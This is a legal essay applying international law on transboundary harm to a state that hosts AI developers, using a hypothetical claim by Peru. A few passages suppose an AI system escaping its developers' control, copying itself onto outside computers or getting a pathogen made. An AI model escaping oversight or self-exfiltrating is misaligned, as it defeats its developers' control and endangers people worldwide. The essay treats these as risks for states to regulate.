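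The Court's 1949 reasoning does not support any argument by Peru that the host state must have known because scientists and the companies themselves have warned for years that AI could be catastrophic. Sailors in 1946 knew that the war had left mines in the Mediterranean, yet the Court asked whether Albania knew about the minefield off Saranda. General warnings would matter more under the wider test, because they give a government a reason to look.

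## The 2001 articles on hazardous activities, applied to an AI training run

A government that never inspects its AI companies would be in a fairly strong legal position under the Corfu Channel judgment, but a much weaker one under the articles on preventing cross-border harm that the International Law Commission finished in 2001. The articles require a state to find out which activities on its territory could cause significant harm abroad, license them and warn the countries at risk. They never became a treaty, but they are detailed enough to apply step by step to a company's preparations for training a model.

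### Why the Commission dealt with prevention first

The Commission's work on state responsibility, which began in 1955, concerned states that break the law. It did not cover harm to people abroad when a state acts lawfully and carefully, such as harm from an accident at a well-run nuclear plant. In 1978 the Commission made such harm a separate topic.

*Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (Pemmaraju, 2023) recounts the history of the articles, whose drafting Pemmaraju led from 1997. Much of the delay came from disputes about who should pay for harm. Julio Barboza, who led the work from 1985 to 1996, first proposed strict liability for the state, and opponents replied that the activities were lawful. Developing countries did not want to answer for plants that multinational companies ran and whose risks their own officials could not assess. They had in mind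 the gas disaster at Bhopal in India, where Union Carbide, an American company, controlled the chemical plant. In 1989 Barboza proposed that a state should answer only if it knew of the danger or had the means of knowing. He later proposed presuming that the state knew unless evidence showed otherwise, but this did not satisfy the developing countries. A country that hosts a foreign company's data center could make the same complaint about AI.

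The Commission made steadier progress on prevention than on compensation. It separated the two in 1992 and decided in 1997 to finish prevention first. The 19 articles of 2001 therefore set out what a state must do before harm occurs, while a separate set of principles, adopted in 2006, covers losses. Tran describes a similar imbalance in research on AI, which has advanced much further on preventing harm than on compensating for it.

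The Commission recommended that states turn the articles into a treaty. The UN General Assembly took note of the articles in 2001 and returned to them every three years from 2007 to 2022 without acting on the recommendation. Its latest resolution, *Consideration of prevention of transboundary harm from hazardous activities* (2022), passed on December 7. In it, the Assembly commended the articles to governments "once again", invited comments on a possible treaty, and put the subject on the agenda of the session that opens in 2027.

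Courts have treated parts of the text as custom. Pemmaraju lists the duty of due diligence, the requirement that a state authorize risky projects only after assessing the cross-border risk, and the duty to inform, consult and negotiate with the states at risk. He is not a neutral judge of his own text, but the river cases support him on impact assessment. His list omits some of the most precise rules, such as the one that lets an affected state ask for a project to stop while the governments talk. He also describes the customary duties as a standard of care for environmental matters. A claimant in an AI case would therefore find some articles harder to rely on than others.

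The Commission's new project on due diligence could change this. Oyarzábal warned the Commission against reducing due diligence to what the 2001 articles contain, since several states told the ICJ that the duty also applies to lesser harm. According to Penelope Ridings's website, governments have been asked for examples of their practice, which could include a host state's rules for its AI firms.

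### Which activities the articles cover

Article 1 has four conditions. The activity must be lawful and take place on a state's territory or otherwise under its jurisdiction or control. It must carry a risk of significant transboundary harm, and the harm must come through the activity's "physical consequences".

The first condition helps Peru, which can demand precautions without having to argue that training a model is illegal. The second is easy to apply if a Californian company trains its model in California. If the company plans the run there but carries it out in a Norwegian data center, both governments probably have duties, because the articles cover activities that a company plans or carries out on a state's territory. If the two governments' claims to jurisdiction conflict, the Commission gives priority to the state where the activity takes place.

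The Commission decided against attaching a list of dangerous activities, partly because new technology would soon make any list out of date. So it does not matter that the text never mentions AI.

Harm is significant if it is more than detectable, even if it is not serious, and it must be measurable by objective standards. The articles cover harm to people, property or the environment, so they are wider than the Rio Declaration.

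The definition of risk matters most for AI. The Commission considers the "combined effect" of an accident's likelihood and the damage it would do. Article 2 covers a high probability of significant harm, a low probability of disastrous harm, and cases in between. It excludes a very low probability of merely significant harm.

Suppose a chemical plant has a 50% chance of a leak that would kill ten people across the border. Its expected death toll is five. A training run with a one in a thousand chance of causing a pandemic that kills five million people has an expected toll of 5,000. The Commission gives no formula for combining probability and harm, and multiplying them is only one way to do it, but the comparison shows why a host state cannot dismiss a risk just because a catastrophe is unlikely. The Commission calls an activity ultrahazardous if its danger rarely materializes but could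 be grave when it does, and it expects much more care from a state that permits such an activity.

The host state's better argument is that the odds are negligible or that nobody knows them. The Commission judges this objectively, by what a properly informed observer knew or should have known at the time. Neither the company's own confidence nor a later disaster settles the matter. The test is difficult to apply to AI because well-informed people disagree about the danger, and the Commission does not explain whose view should count. Still, it suits Peru better than the Corfu Channel reasoning did, because Peru no longer has to prove what officials actually knew.

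An activity that was safe at first can also become risky later. The Commission's examples are a reservoir that an earthquake weakens and a structure in which scientists discover a flaw. By the same reasoning, a model that looked harmless when the company trained it would come under the articles once researchers found an easy way around its safeguards.

### Whether harm from AI is "physical"

The fourth condition, that physical effects across the border cause the harm, is the main obstacle to applying the articles to AI. The Commission added it to keep the topic manageable. It thought this was the most effective way to exclude harm from a state's monetary or social policies, such as an interest rate rise that ruins a neighbor's exporters.

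Its commentary makes the condition stricter by requiring that the activity itself "have a physical quality" and that the consequences flow from that quality. The Commission's example is a stockpile of weapons. The articles can cover the risk that the stockpile blows up, because explosives are dangerous by nature, but not the risk that someone fires the weapons in a war, because storing weapons does not entail using them. The Commission wrote nothing about software, so what follows is inferred from this example.

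**A pandemic from a designed pathogen.** The easiest case is a laboratory accident. If a company hires biologists to check whether its model's instructions work and a virus leaks, both the activity and its consequences are physical. The case is harder if a criminal makes the virus with the model's help. The pandemic is as physical as the fumes from Trail, but it happens because the criminal chose to misuse the model. The host state would compare the criminal to an army that fires the stockpiled weapons. Peru could reply that giving millions of strangers access to a model is very different from keeping weapons under guard, and that misuse by a few of them is a risk inherent in the activity. I think the stockpile example favors the host state here.

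Peru has a stronger case if the system escapes its developers and gets a pathogen made without any human wanting it, which is more like an explosion in the arsenal. The host state would still argue that an arsenal explodes because of its chemistry, whereas a model is dangerous because of the information it contains. Peru could point to the chips and the electricity, but this reply is weak because the deaths would not come from either. It would do better to argue that the physical-consequences condition was meant to exclude economic policy, such as setting interest rates, and that an escaped system that causes a pandemic has little in common with that.

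When software brings down a foreign power grid, only data crosses the border, and the physical effects all occur in the country under attack, where generators stop and hospital equipment fails. Article 2 defines transboundary harm by where the harm happens and does not require anything to travel, though a strict reader would require something material to cross, as the sulfur dioxide did. If "transboundary" means the same thing when the Commission writes of physical consequences, a blackout in Lima qualifies. The host state could still object that the software has no physical quality, and if a criminal used the model to write it, the stockpile objection also applies.

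A financial collapse almost certainly falls outside the articles, because article 1 covers only harm caused by an activity's physical consequences. The banks' losses are harm to property, but nothing physical causes them. People might later go hungry, but that physical effect would result from the economic harm.

Disinformation falls outside the articles too, even if it leads to riots, because it works by changing what people believe, and they then decide what to do. Its effects would also be very hard to measure by objective standards.

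A host state may still have other duties when a case falls outside the articles. Article 18 preserves those duties, and the Commission warns against inferring anything about them from the articles' scope. Peru could rely on the no-harm rule instead. Pemmaraju thinks parts of the articles could gradually extend to cyberattacks, although he says some risks without physical consequences need "treatment on a different basis".

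### Before the run: a license and a risk assessment

Suppose a Californian company plans to train a model with ten times the computing power it used for its last one. For several months after training, it will not sell the model, but its staff will use it for research. The company's scientists think the model may be able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, and that it could escape their control. Suppose also that the United States has accepted the articles as binding, which it has not, and that the risk counts as physical.

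Under article 3, the United States must take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant harm abroad "or at any event to minimize the risk thereof". According to the Commission, a state may settle for minimizing the risk only if full prevention is not possible, and it must then aim to reduce the risk to the lowest point. The surest way to prevent harm from a training run is not to hold it, but the article does not require a ban because the Commission treats the duty as one of due diligence.

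When a private company carries out the activity, the state doesn't have to run the laboratory, but it must create suitable rules and enforce them, with inspections and enough trained staff. The Commission mentions that after the Swiss drug company Sandoz polluted the Rhine in 1986, Switzerland's government acknowledged that it had failed to regulate its pharmaceutical industry adequately. The Commission expects states to take the care of "a good Government", and officials must keep up with the technology.

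Article 3 also applies to a government that prefers not to know which activities are risky. The duty includes taking appropriate steps to identify them, and it continues over time. A government that required no reports and asked no questions would breach that part of the article, regardless of what its officials knew about this particular model.

Article 6 requires the company to get the government's permission before it starts. The state may choose the form of the permission, but it cannot leave the decision to the company. The requirement also covers major changes, and the Commission's examples include added production capacity and large-scale use of new technology. A tenfold increase in computing power looks like a major change. A law that applied only when the company put the model on sale would not be enough, because the danger starts with training and internal use.

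Models already in operation need permission too. The Commission would allow companies some time to comply, and lets the host state decide whether they must stop in the meantime. If the state refuses permission, the Commission assumes that the state will stop the activity. If a company breaks the terms of its license, the state must act, and must withdraw the license if necessary.

Under article 7, the government must base its decision on an assessment of the possible harm to other countries. The company may write the assessment itself, and the Commission says operators normally do. But the Commission presumes that the state will appoint an authority to evaluate the assessment and accept responsibility for that authority's conclusions. So if the company wrongly concluded that its model could not help make a weapon, and the authority agreed, the United States could not blame the company's report.

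The article requires the assessment to cover harm abroad but leaves the rest of its contents mostly to national law. Pemmaraju admits that any assessment based on uncertain science will be subjective. This is a particular problem for a training run, because the model does not exist yet and the company can only offer forecasts based on earlier models. The sensible reading is that the government should license the work in stages, with one assessment before training and another, based on tests of the finished model, before staff may use it. This is not explicit in the articles, but the continuing nature of the duty supports it.

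The Commission's signs of a risky activity, such as closeness to a border or the use of listed substances, would not identify a data center as risky. Regulators would need another sign, most obviously the amount of computing power used.

### Notification, consultation and the balance of interests

If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm abroad, article 8 requires the United States to notify the states likely to be affected and to send them the assessment and the technical information behind it, including the analysis as well as the raw data. The United States does not have to do new research for them.

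The government must then wait up to six months for their replies before it decides whether to license the run. If the risk is a pandemic, every other country is likely to be affected, so more than 190 governments could reply. The Commission mostly had a few neighboring states in mind. It suggests that information that concerns many states may pass through an international organization, and a host state could plausibly send its notices that way. I expect host states to resist this rule more than almost any other in the text, because six months is a long time for a company racing its competitors.

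Once Peru has the notice, it can ask for consultations under article 9, and the United States may not refuse. The two governments must agree at the start on a reasonable time frame and negotiate in good faith to find precautions that both can accept. Peru has no veto, because the Commission thought a veto would let an affected state block an activity in bad faith. If the talks fail, the United States may license the run anyway, but it must take Peru's interests into account, and Peru keeps whatever legal rights it had.

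Article 10 lists the factors that the governments must weigh. Some of them help Peru:

- How great the risk is, and whether anyone could prevent or repair the harm. A state cannot repair a pandemic that has killed millions of people.
- Whether the company could do the work differently. It might, for example, remove research on dangerous viruses from the training data, or train a smaller model.

Others help the United States:

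- The importance of the activity, including its social, economic and technical advantages for the host state. The government would talk about new medicines and economic growth.
- Whether the activity can survive the cost of the precautions. The Commission says that prevention should not cost so much that the activity stops being economically viable.
- How much the affected state will contribute to the cost, and what standards it applies to similar activities of its own. Peru has little money to offer, and China would have to explain its own rules.

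The list of factors in article 10 is open, and the Commission gives no factor more weight than another. Some governments asked whether this balancing weakens the duty of care. Pemmaraju replied, in a draft report of the International Law Commission, that it only defines the duty in a way both sides can accept, without weakening it. That answer is less reassuring for frontier AI than for an ordinary factory, because article 10 sets no level of risk that is too high for benefits to justify. A host state that honestly believed in enormous benefits could accept a small chance of killing a great many foreigners and claim that it had followed the article.

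If the United States never notified anyone, Peru could start the process itself under article 11. It would need reasonable grounds and a documented explanation, because the Commission requires more than a vague fear. The company's published risk reports would be the obvious evidence. The United States would have to reply with reasons, and if Peru was not satisfied, the two would have to consult promptly. During consultations the United States must, if Peru asks, take feasible steps to reduce the risk and "where appropriate, to suspend the activity in question for a reasonable period". This is the nearest thing in the articles to a right to demand a pause in training, but "where appropriate" leaves the host state plenty of room to refuse, and any pause would be temporary.

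### The public, secrets and emergencies

Article 13 requires governments to tell the public at risk about the activity and the harm it might do, and to find out what people think. This includes the public abroad, so the family in Peru should hear about the training run and have a chance to comment. If the United States cannot easily reach people there directly, it can send the information through the Peruvian government. A risk report on the company's website would meet only half the requirement, since nobody has asked readers for their views. The government must listen to those views but does not have to follow them.

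Under article 14, the United States may withhold information that is vital to its national security or to protecting industrial secrets, or that concerns intellectual property. For an AI company, that could cover the model's weights (the numbers produced by training that make the model work) and the details of its training methods. Some of this secrecy is justified on safety grounds, because the exact questions that get a model to explain how to make a virus are themselves dangerous.

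The Commission calls the exception narrow. A state that uses it must still cooperate in good faith and provide as much information as it can, such as a general description of the risk and the type and extent of the harm. So the United States could keep the weights and the dangerous questions to itself, but it should tell Peru that the model may help people make biological weapons and how severe the harm might be. The exception covers only sharing information, so it does not excuse the United States from licensing the run or assessing the risk. Its weakness is that no outsider checks whether a secret is vital.

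Article 16 requires contingency plans, which the United States should prepare with other countries and international organizations where appropriate. The Commission thinks these should include early warning systems. For this company, a plan might list who can shut the model down and which foreign officials to call. It would also have to cover theft of the model's weights, because nobody can recall stolen copies.

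Article 17 requires the United States to notify the countries at risk of an emergency immediately and by the fastest means it has. In the example, it would be an emergency if a thief copied the weights or if the model copied itself onto computers outside the company. The duty starts when the state learns of the emergency, so it has little effect unless the government also makes companies report such events at once. The United States must also pass on "all relevant and available information". According to the commentary, the secrecy exception applies to information that states owe under articles 8, 12 and 13, and article 17 is not among them. On that reading, the United States could not cite trade secrets to justify giving Peru an incomplete warning.

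The duty to exchange information can outlast the activity. The Commission gives the example of nuclear waste, which remains dangerous after a plant closes. Stolen model weights would be a similar case, because they would remain dangerous even if the company deleted its own copy and went out of business.

### When the governments cannot agree

If Peru thinks the assessment is wrong and the United States stands by it, Article 19 requires them to settle the dispute by any peaceful means they both accept, such as mediation, arbitration or a court case. If they cannot agree on a method within six months, either one can insist on a fact-finding commission. According to Pemmaraju, many members of the International Law Commission opposed compulsory dispute settlement, but they generally agreed on compulsory fact-finding because these disputes tend to depend on evidence.

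Each government would appoint one member, and the two members would choose a chair from a third country. If they could not agree within three months, either government could ask the UN Secretary-General to appoint the chair. The United States could not block the commission by refusing to appoint its member, because the Secretary-General would then appoint a sole member. Such commissions can usually hear witnesses and visit sites, so this one might get foreign experts into the laboratory, which Peru could not lawfully do on its own.

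The governments must consider the commission's report in good faith but need not accept it. The report may also come too late, because the two waiting periods add up to nine months before the investigation starts. Unless the United States had agreed to suspend the run, the company could have finished training the model by then.

If the United States skipped these steps, the training run would not become unlawful for that reason. The Commission says the state could be responsible for its own failure, but does not say what Peru could claim if the model never harmed anyone.

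## The river cases: whether a state can be in breach before damage occurs

Suppose the United States lets a company train a dangerous model without assessing the risk to other countries, and the model never harms anyone. It is unclear whether the United States has broken the law. This hardly matters for ordinary pollution, because the victims can sue after the damage occurs. But the worst kind of AI catastrophe might leave no court to hear the case and nobody to bring it. If a state breaches its duty only when damage occurs, nobody could enforce the duty against that kind of risk.

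The ICJ came close to answering this question in two disputes over Latin American rivers. In both, it found that a government had prepared a project unlawfully, even though the neighboring country had not proved that the project caused significant harm.

### Pulp mills on the River Uruguay

The River Uruguay forms part of the border between Uruguay and Argentina. Under a 1975 treaty, a country planning works that might significantly affect the river had to inform a joint commission and, if the other country objected, negotiate. Uruguay authorized two foreign companies to build pulp mills near Fray Bentos before taking these steps. Argentina sued in 2006. One company gave up the site, and the other opened its mill in 2007.

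In Pulp Mills (2010), the ICJ found that Uruguay had broken its duties to inform and negotiate. It also found that Argentina had not proved that the working mill was polluting the river in breach of the treaty.

Lawyers call the duties to assess, notify and consult procedural, because they govern the steps a state takes before it decides. The duty to protect the river is substantive. Argentina argued that the two kinds of duty were so closely linked that breaching the procedural ones meant breaching the substantive ones. The Court did not accept this, as Brunnée points out in *Procedure and Substance in International Environmental Law*. It agreed that the duties worked together and explained, in a passage McIntyre quotes, that procedural duties are narrower and more specific, which makes the broadly worded substantive ones easier to carry out. But it held that a state answers for each kind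 separately.

Argentina wanted the mill dismantled, but the Court refused because Uruguay had broken only procedural duties. It held that declaring the breach was a sufficient remedy. It also held that the treaty did not stop Uruguay from building once the period for negotiations had ended.

The mills belonged to private companies, so the case shows that a state can be in breach for failing to meet a duty before it licenses a private business. But Uruguay's duty to inform Argentina came from their treaty, and no treaty requires the United States to inform Peru about AI projects.

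What the Court said about impact assessment helps Peru more. It held that a state must assess a proposed industrial activity that may do significant harm across a border, and called this "a requirement under general international law". The rule therefore does not depend on a treaty, but the case concerned only the environment. The Court added that a state that skips the assessment has not exercised due diligence.

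The state must complete the assessment before the project starts and, where necessary, monitor the project's effects for as long as it lasts. The Court left the contents of the assessment to each state's own law or licensing process, provided that the state takes due care over them. It also rejected Argentina's complaint about the quality of Uruguay's assessment.

### A road without an assessment

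The ICJ's *Judgment of 16 December 2015* (2015) decided two lawsuits between Costa Rica and Nicaragua. The San Juan River belongs to Nicaragua, but for much of its length the south bank is Costa Rican. Nicaragua began dredging the river in October 2010. Two months later Costa Rica began building a road about 160 kilometers long, 108 of them along the river. Each country accused the other of harming its environment and of failing to assess the risk.

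The Court considered the road's risk as it stood at the end of 2010, when construction was starting. The project was large, and about half of the riverside stretch lay within 100 meters of the water, in places within five meters. Much of the road would cross slopes, some of them newly cleared of forest, in a region with hurricanes and earthquakes. Soil could easily wash into the river, which ran through a protected wetland on the Nicaraguan side. The Court concluded that Costa Rica should have carried out an assessment before construction began.

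Costa Rica offered several excuses that a host state might also use for AI:

- **It had already looked into the risk.** Costa Rica's lawyer told the Court that officials had made a preliminary assessment and found no danger. The Court accepted that a state may check for risk in this way, but Costa Rica produced no evidence that anyone had done it.
- **There was an emergency.** Nicaraguan troops had entered territory that both countries claimed, and Costa Rica issued a decree that, it said, exempted the road from assessment. The Court answered that an exemption in a country's own law does not affect its international duty. It also found no emergency that justified skipping the assessment, since the road would take years to finish and Costa Rica issued the decree after work had begun.
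- **It had studied the effects later.** Costa Rica produced studies from 2012, 2013 and 2015. The Court rejected them because they measured the effects of stretches already built and did not evaluate the risk of future harm.

A government that let its AI firms skip assessments because it was racing a rival country would be making something like the emergency argument. That argument would be hard to make for a training program that lasts for years, though the Court left open whether a real emergency could excuse a state. The point about late studies is harder to avoid, because a government that first examined a model after the company had been using it for months would have assessed it too late.

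Nicaragua then had to prove harm, and it failed. The Court rejected its argument that any measurable increase in sediment was significant. On the figures before the Court, the road contributed at most 2% of the sediment in a river that naturally carried a lot of it. Nicaragua controlled the river and could have taken samples, but it relied mostly on models and estimates. It had no evidence of harm to fish, and it could not show that the road caused differences in the river's smaller animals.

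Nicaragua also warned that trucks might spill toxic materials into the water. The Court called these arguments about future risks "speculative" and said they failed to show any harm. This weakens Peru's case, because its complaint about a catastrophe that has not happened also concerns future risk. But Costa Rica had rules that kept hazardous cargo off the road, and the United States might have no comparable rule for a dangerous model.

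The Court dismissed the substantive claim because Nicaragua had not proved significant harm, but it found unanimously that Costa Rica had broken international law by failing to assess the risk. The judgment is binding, and the duty to assess applies even without a treaty.

Nicaragua's only remedy was a declaration that Costa Rica had breached its duty. The Court would not order Costa Rica to stop anything, because the missing assessment was not then affecting Nicaragua's rights and was unlikely to do so. It refused compensation and restoration of the riverbank because Nicaragua had not proved harm. It also refused to order assessments for future works, because courts presume states will act in good faith.

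### Dredging that needed no assessment

Costa Rica lost its own complaint that Nicaragua had failed to assess the cross-border effects of its dredging program. In 2006 Nicaragua had studied its dredging plans and concluded that they would not significantly affect the flow of Costa Rica's Colorado River, and experts for both sides later agreed. The ICJ held that the program carried no risk of significant cross-border harm, so Nicaragua did not have to assess that harm or notify Costa Rica.

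In this part of the judgment, the Court extended the Pulp Mills rule from industrial projects to any proposed activity that may have a significant adverse impact across a border. It also held that a state must first find out whether a project carries a risk of significant harm and, if it does, carry out a full assessment. If the assessment confirms the risk, the state must notify and consult the country that could be harmed, where that is necessary to decide on precautions.

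This order creates a problem for Peru. The Court did not consider whether Costa Rica should have notified Nicaragua about the road, because Costa Rica had never done the assessment. Brunnée suggests the Court may have thought either that the duty to notify arises only after an assessment has found a risk, or that the missing assessment already proved a lack of care. On the first explanation, a government that never assessed its AI firms would breach the duty to assess but never owe the duty to notify.

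Donoghue (2015), in *Separate opinion of Judge Donoghue*, argued against reading the judgment so strictly. She wrote that a state may need information from its neighbor before it can assess the risk, and that only Nicaragua could take samples from the San Juan. An AI firm's government might likewise need to ask Peru how well its hospitals could cope with a new disease.

The Court's reasoning about the dredging also relied on hindsight. It used expert evidence from the lawsuit to decide whether there had been a risk when Nicaragua made its plans. Dugard (2015), whom Costa Rica had appointed for the case because it had no judge of its nationality on the Court, objected to this in *Separate Opinion of Judge ad hoc Dugard*. According to Brunnée, Dugard feared that a state could skip an assessment and later argue that, since no harm had followed, it had never had a duty to take care. He wanted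 courts to treat assessment as a separate rule that applies whenever there is a risk, which takes much less evidence to prove than harm.

His concern applies even more to AI. A model with a one in a thousand chance of causing a pandemic will almost certainly not cause one, so judges who looked back at the result would nearly always conclude that there had been nothing to assess. For the road, the Court instead considered the risk as of 2010. A claimant in an AI case should rely on that part of the judgment.

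### Two judges and one duty of care

Donoghue and Dugard both thought that a state could be in breach without causing damage, but for different reasons. Dugard considered the requirement to carry out an impact assessment a separate rule of customary law. Donoghue doubted that states' practice supported such a specific rule. She thought the only relevant rule was the general duty of due diligence, which covers every stage of a project, from planning to monitoring. A state that plans a project carelessly breaches this duty even if no harm follows. If harm does follow, the breach is the same, but the state owes more to the victims. She therefore saw no use in dividing duties into procedural and substantive ones.

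Donoghue also explained why the Court had heard so little evidence against a duty to notify and consult. Costa Rica and Nicaragua each accused the other of breaching that duty, so neither had a reason to mention countries that don't follow it. The United States would have good reason to mention them if Peru sued it over AI. Under Donoghue's approach, though, disproving the specific rule would not be enough to clear a host state. She wrote that a state would be "hard pressed" to explain going ahead with a risky project that it had not assessed.

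Her opinion sets aside ultrahazardous activities and private activities that are not attributable to the state. She said that much of it would also apply to a state that authorizes a risky activity, so it would probably cover a government that licenses training runs. It is less clear that it would cover a government that neither licenses nor regulates AI firms.

### The rule that a breach needs an event

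The main argument that a state cannot be in breach before damage occurs comes from a case about genocide. In 2007 the ICJ held that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent genocide because it had done nothing to prevent the murder of thousands of men and boys at Srebrenica in July 1995. Although the duty to act begins as soon as a state should know of a serious risk, the Court held that a state can be responsible for failing to prevent genocide only if genocide takes place. A state that could have stopped the killers and did nothing is therefore not in breach if they give up their plan.

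The Court took this from Article 14(3) of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility. Under that article, a state required to prevent a given event breaches its obligation when the event occurs. The Commission's commentary gives the Trail smelter as an example, and treats Canada's obligation to prevent air pollution as breached for as long as the pollution continued.

If this rule governs AI, the United States would have a duty to act now but could not be in breach of it until the catastrophe began. A host state's lawyers would have good support for this position. The 2007 judgment addresses the question directly, and the Court called Article 14(3) a general rule. The Court limited its account of what the duty to prevent requires to the Genocide Convention, but it did not say the same of the rule about timing.

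Peru's best reply is that Article 14(3) applies only to duties to prevent a given event. Such a duty is like a law against causing death by careless driving, which nobody can break unless someone dies. A state breaches a duty to take proper care by failing to take that care, even if no harm follows, much as a driver can break a speed limit on an empty road.

The law of state responsibility has no general requirement of damage, so whether a breach requires it depends on the rule the state has broken. McIntyre quotes James Crawford, who led the Commission's work on the 2001 articles, on this point. The dispute is therefore about whether the duty of prevention itself requires damage, and each side can cite the ICJ.

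Peru can also avoid the dispute by relying on the duty to assess. Even if the general duty of prevention is subject to Article 14(3), the duty to assess is not a duty to prevent an event. A state breaches that duty if the project starts without an assessment. The judgment against Costa Rica confirms this, since the Court found a breach of the duty to assess while rejecting the claim about harm.

### What the Court said in 2025

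In July 2025 the ICJ answered questions from the UN General Assembly about states' duties on climate change. Its opinion, reproduced in the General Assembly's *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025), contains the Court's clearest statements so far on breach without damage.

The Court said that the duty of prevention arises when there is a risk of significant harm, even if no harm has yet occurred. It concluded that a state that does not exercise due diligence to prevent that harm "commits an internationally wrongful act", and gave failure to carry out impact assessments as an example.

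Later in the opinion, the Court said that a state is responsible for a wrongful act that can be attributed to it "whether the act causes harm or not". A state that asks for reparation must show that the wrongful act caused the damage, but the duty to stop a continuing breach applies regardless of harm. To stop the breach, a state may have to revoke the laws, licenses or other measures that made it up. The state must still perform the duty it broke.

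Brunnée's *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025), written two weeks after the opinion, treats it as settling the question. She writes that the river judgments had appeared to make harm a condition of breaching the duty of prevention, and that the Court has now made clear it is not. A state needs to prove harm only if it wants compensation. In her view, a state could breach both the duty of prevention and the separate duty to assess by failing to assess the risks of activities on its territory.

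This is probably the better reading, but the opinion is less conclusive than she suggests. She relies on the statement that responsibility does not depend on whether an act causes harm. Crawford makes that point about the law of responsibility in general, and it leaves open whether a particular duty requires harm. The Court's statement about failing to exercise due diligence is better evidence because it directly concerns the duty of prevention.

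Another passage suggests that a breach requires harm. When it discussed responsibility for cumulative emissions, the Court described the wrongful act as "actions or omissions causing significant harm to the climate system" in breach of a state's obligations. A host state could quote that sentence in its defense. The General Assembly had asked specifically about states that had caused significant harm, and the Court found that greenhouse gases were already causing it. The Court therefore did not have to decide whether a careless state is in breach when no harm has occurred. It also did not settle when a breach begins. Some governments had cited Article 14, on breaches that continue over time, but the Court left such questions to individual cases.

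The 2025 opinion is advisory, while the 2007 judgment was binding on Bosnia and Serbia. But the opinion is more recent, it concerns the duty of prevention in environmental law, and its conclusions were unanimous. A court deciding whether a careless host state had breached the duty before any disaster would more likely follow the opinion. This prediction would be much less certain if the claim concerned something other than the environment, such as an attack on banks.

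### Solar geoengineering

Some scholars argue that the duty of prevention already limits solar geoengineering, although nobody has used it. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight back into space, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere from aircraft. It could disrupt the monsoon or damage the ozone layer, and temperatures would jump if a country suddenly stopped spraying. As with frontier AI, one country could act alone and impose the risk on everyone.

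Sulyok (2025), in *Can International Law Limit Our Technological Imagination?*, argues that the duty of prevention looks backward, to repairing damage, and forward, to avoiding it. Writing two months before the climate opinion, she found no judgment that held a state in breach of the forward-looking part without material harm. She evidently did not count the finding against Costa Rica, which concerned the separate duty to assess. She maintains that the forward-looking part is still binding, and describes three ways to read it:

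- A state must give up a technology that would cause significant harm across borders, at least until it can rule out that harm with certainty.
- A state may develop the technology if it meets conditions such as assessing the impact, acting cautiously and being open about its plans.
- A state may go ahead, and has only to reduce the side effects and deal with the harm.

Sulyok rejects the last reading because it would reduce a duty of prevention to little more than a duty to clean up. She cites the ICJ's remark in the genocide case that a state cannot satisfy a duty to prevent something it actively takes part in. A government that knowingly caused the harm by spraying particles would be actively taking part in it.

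The argument fits AI less well. Spraying particles into the upper atmosphere changes other countries' weather by design. Most training runs harm nobody, and a government that licenses a private company is not taking part in a catastrophe that neither of them wants. The river cases also do not support a ban. The Court let Uruguay's mill keep running and did not stop Costa Rica's road. Sulyok mentions the European Union's AI Act, which prohibits some uses of AI outright, as an example of the strictest approach, but the EU's own legislation does not show that custom requires other states to adopt the same prohibitions.

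The second reading is the closest to what the ICJ has decided. It would let a host state proceed with risky training, but only after a serious assessment and with precautions that matched the danger. A government that never examines its AI firms would fall far short of that standard.

States may agree by treaty to depart from custom among themselves, but they cannot use a treaty to impose a burden on a country that has not consented. Sulyok concludes that a treaty authorizing geoengineering would not cancel its parties' duty to non-consenting countries that would suffer the side effects. If the duty also covers AI, the United States and China could not end their duty to Peru by making a treaty with each other. The few states that host AI firms also could not change the custom just by ignoring the duty, because a new custom needs support from the states whose interests it specially affects.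 Sulyok argues that these include the countries that would bear the harm.

### When the duty arises, when it is broken and what follows

Much of the confusion comes from treating when the duty to prevent harm arises and when a state breaches it as one question. The duty arises when there is a risk of significant harm. Even in its 2007 genocide judgment, the International Court of Justice said it would be absurd for a duty to prevent to begin only when the killing did. A state that hosts an AI developer therefore cannot say that it owes another state, such as Peru, nothing until a model hurts someone.

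The timing of a breach is disputed. The duty to assess is the easiest case, since a state breaks it by letting a project start without an assessment. The general duty of prevention is harder, because under the 2025 opinion a state breaks it by failing to take care, but under Article 14(3) it does so only when the harm occurs.

Whether Peru must show damage depends on the remedy it wants. It does not need to show damage to get a declaration that a state has broken the law, or an order to stop a continuing breach. It does for compensation, or for an order to restore things to how they were before. It must also show a "sufficiently direct and certain" link between the breach and the damage, a test that the climate opinion takes from earlier cases. A government that says there was no breach because there was no damage is therefore applying a condition for compensation to the question of whether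 a breach occurred.

An order to stop would matter most before a catastrophe. The ICJ denied Nicaragua such an order because the missing assessment no longer affected Nicaragua's rights. Peru would have a better argument if a company were still using an unassessed model that could help people make biological weapons. A court might order the government to carry out the assessment, and perhaps to suspend the license until it was done. No court has made such an order about AI.

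The table applies these rules to three cases. It assumes that the duties extend to AI, that the firm's work carried a risk of significant harm to Peru from the start, and that a court has the power to hear the claim.

| What happened | Has the duty arisen? | Has the host state broken it? | What could Peru obtain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government never assessed the firm's work, and no harm has occurred | Yes | It has broken the duty to assess, as Costa Rica did. It has also broken the general duty of prevention on the 2025 opinion, but not under Article 14(3). | A declaration, and possibly an order to carry out the assessment if the work is continuing. No compensation. |
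| The government assessed the work badly, and no harm has occurred | Yes | It has broken the duty to assess if it took too little care over the assessment. An honest and careful assessment that reached the wrong conclusion is not a breach. The disagreement over the general duty is the same as above. | A declaration, and possibly an order to do the assessment properly. Peru would find this harder to prove, because states have wide freedom over what an assessment contains. |
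| The firm's model caused significant harm in Peru | Yes | Only if the government failed to take proper care. The 2025 opinion and Article 14(3) lead to the same answer here. | Compensation, if Peru can show that the government's lack of care caused the damage, as well as a declaration and an order to stop any continuing breach. |

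## Seabed mining: how a state must supervise private contractors

A host state that took proper care in supervising its AI firms would owe Peru no compensation even after a disaster, so Peru's claim would depend heavily on what proper care involves. The river cases mostly concern what a government must do before a project starts. The fullest judicial account of how a government must supervise a private company doing risky, little-understood work concerns deep-seabed mining.

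### Why Nauru asked for advice

Under the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, the minerals on the seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction are the common heritage of mankind. The convention set up the International Seabed Authority to control mining there. A private company may explore or mine only if it has a contract with the Authority and is sponsored by the state whose nationality it holds. If another state or its nationals control the company, it also needs that state's sponsorship, and any state may refuse to sponsor. The convention binds only states, so its rules are applied to companies through the states that sponsor them.

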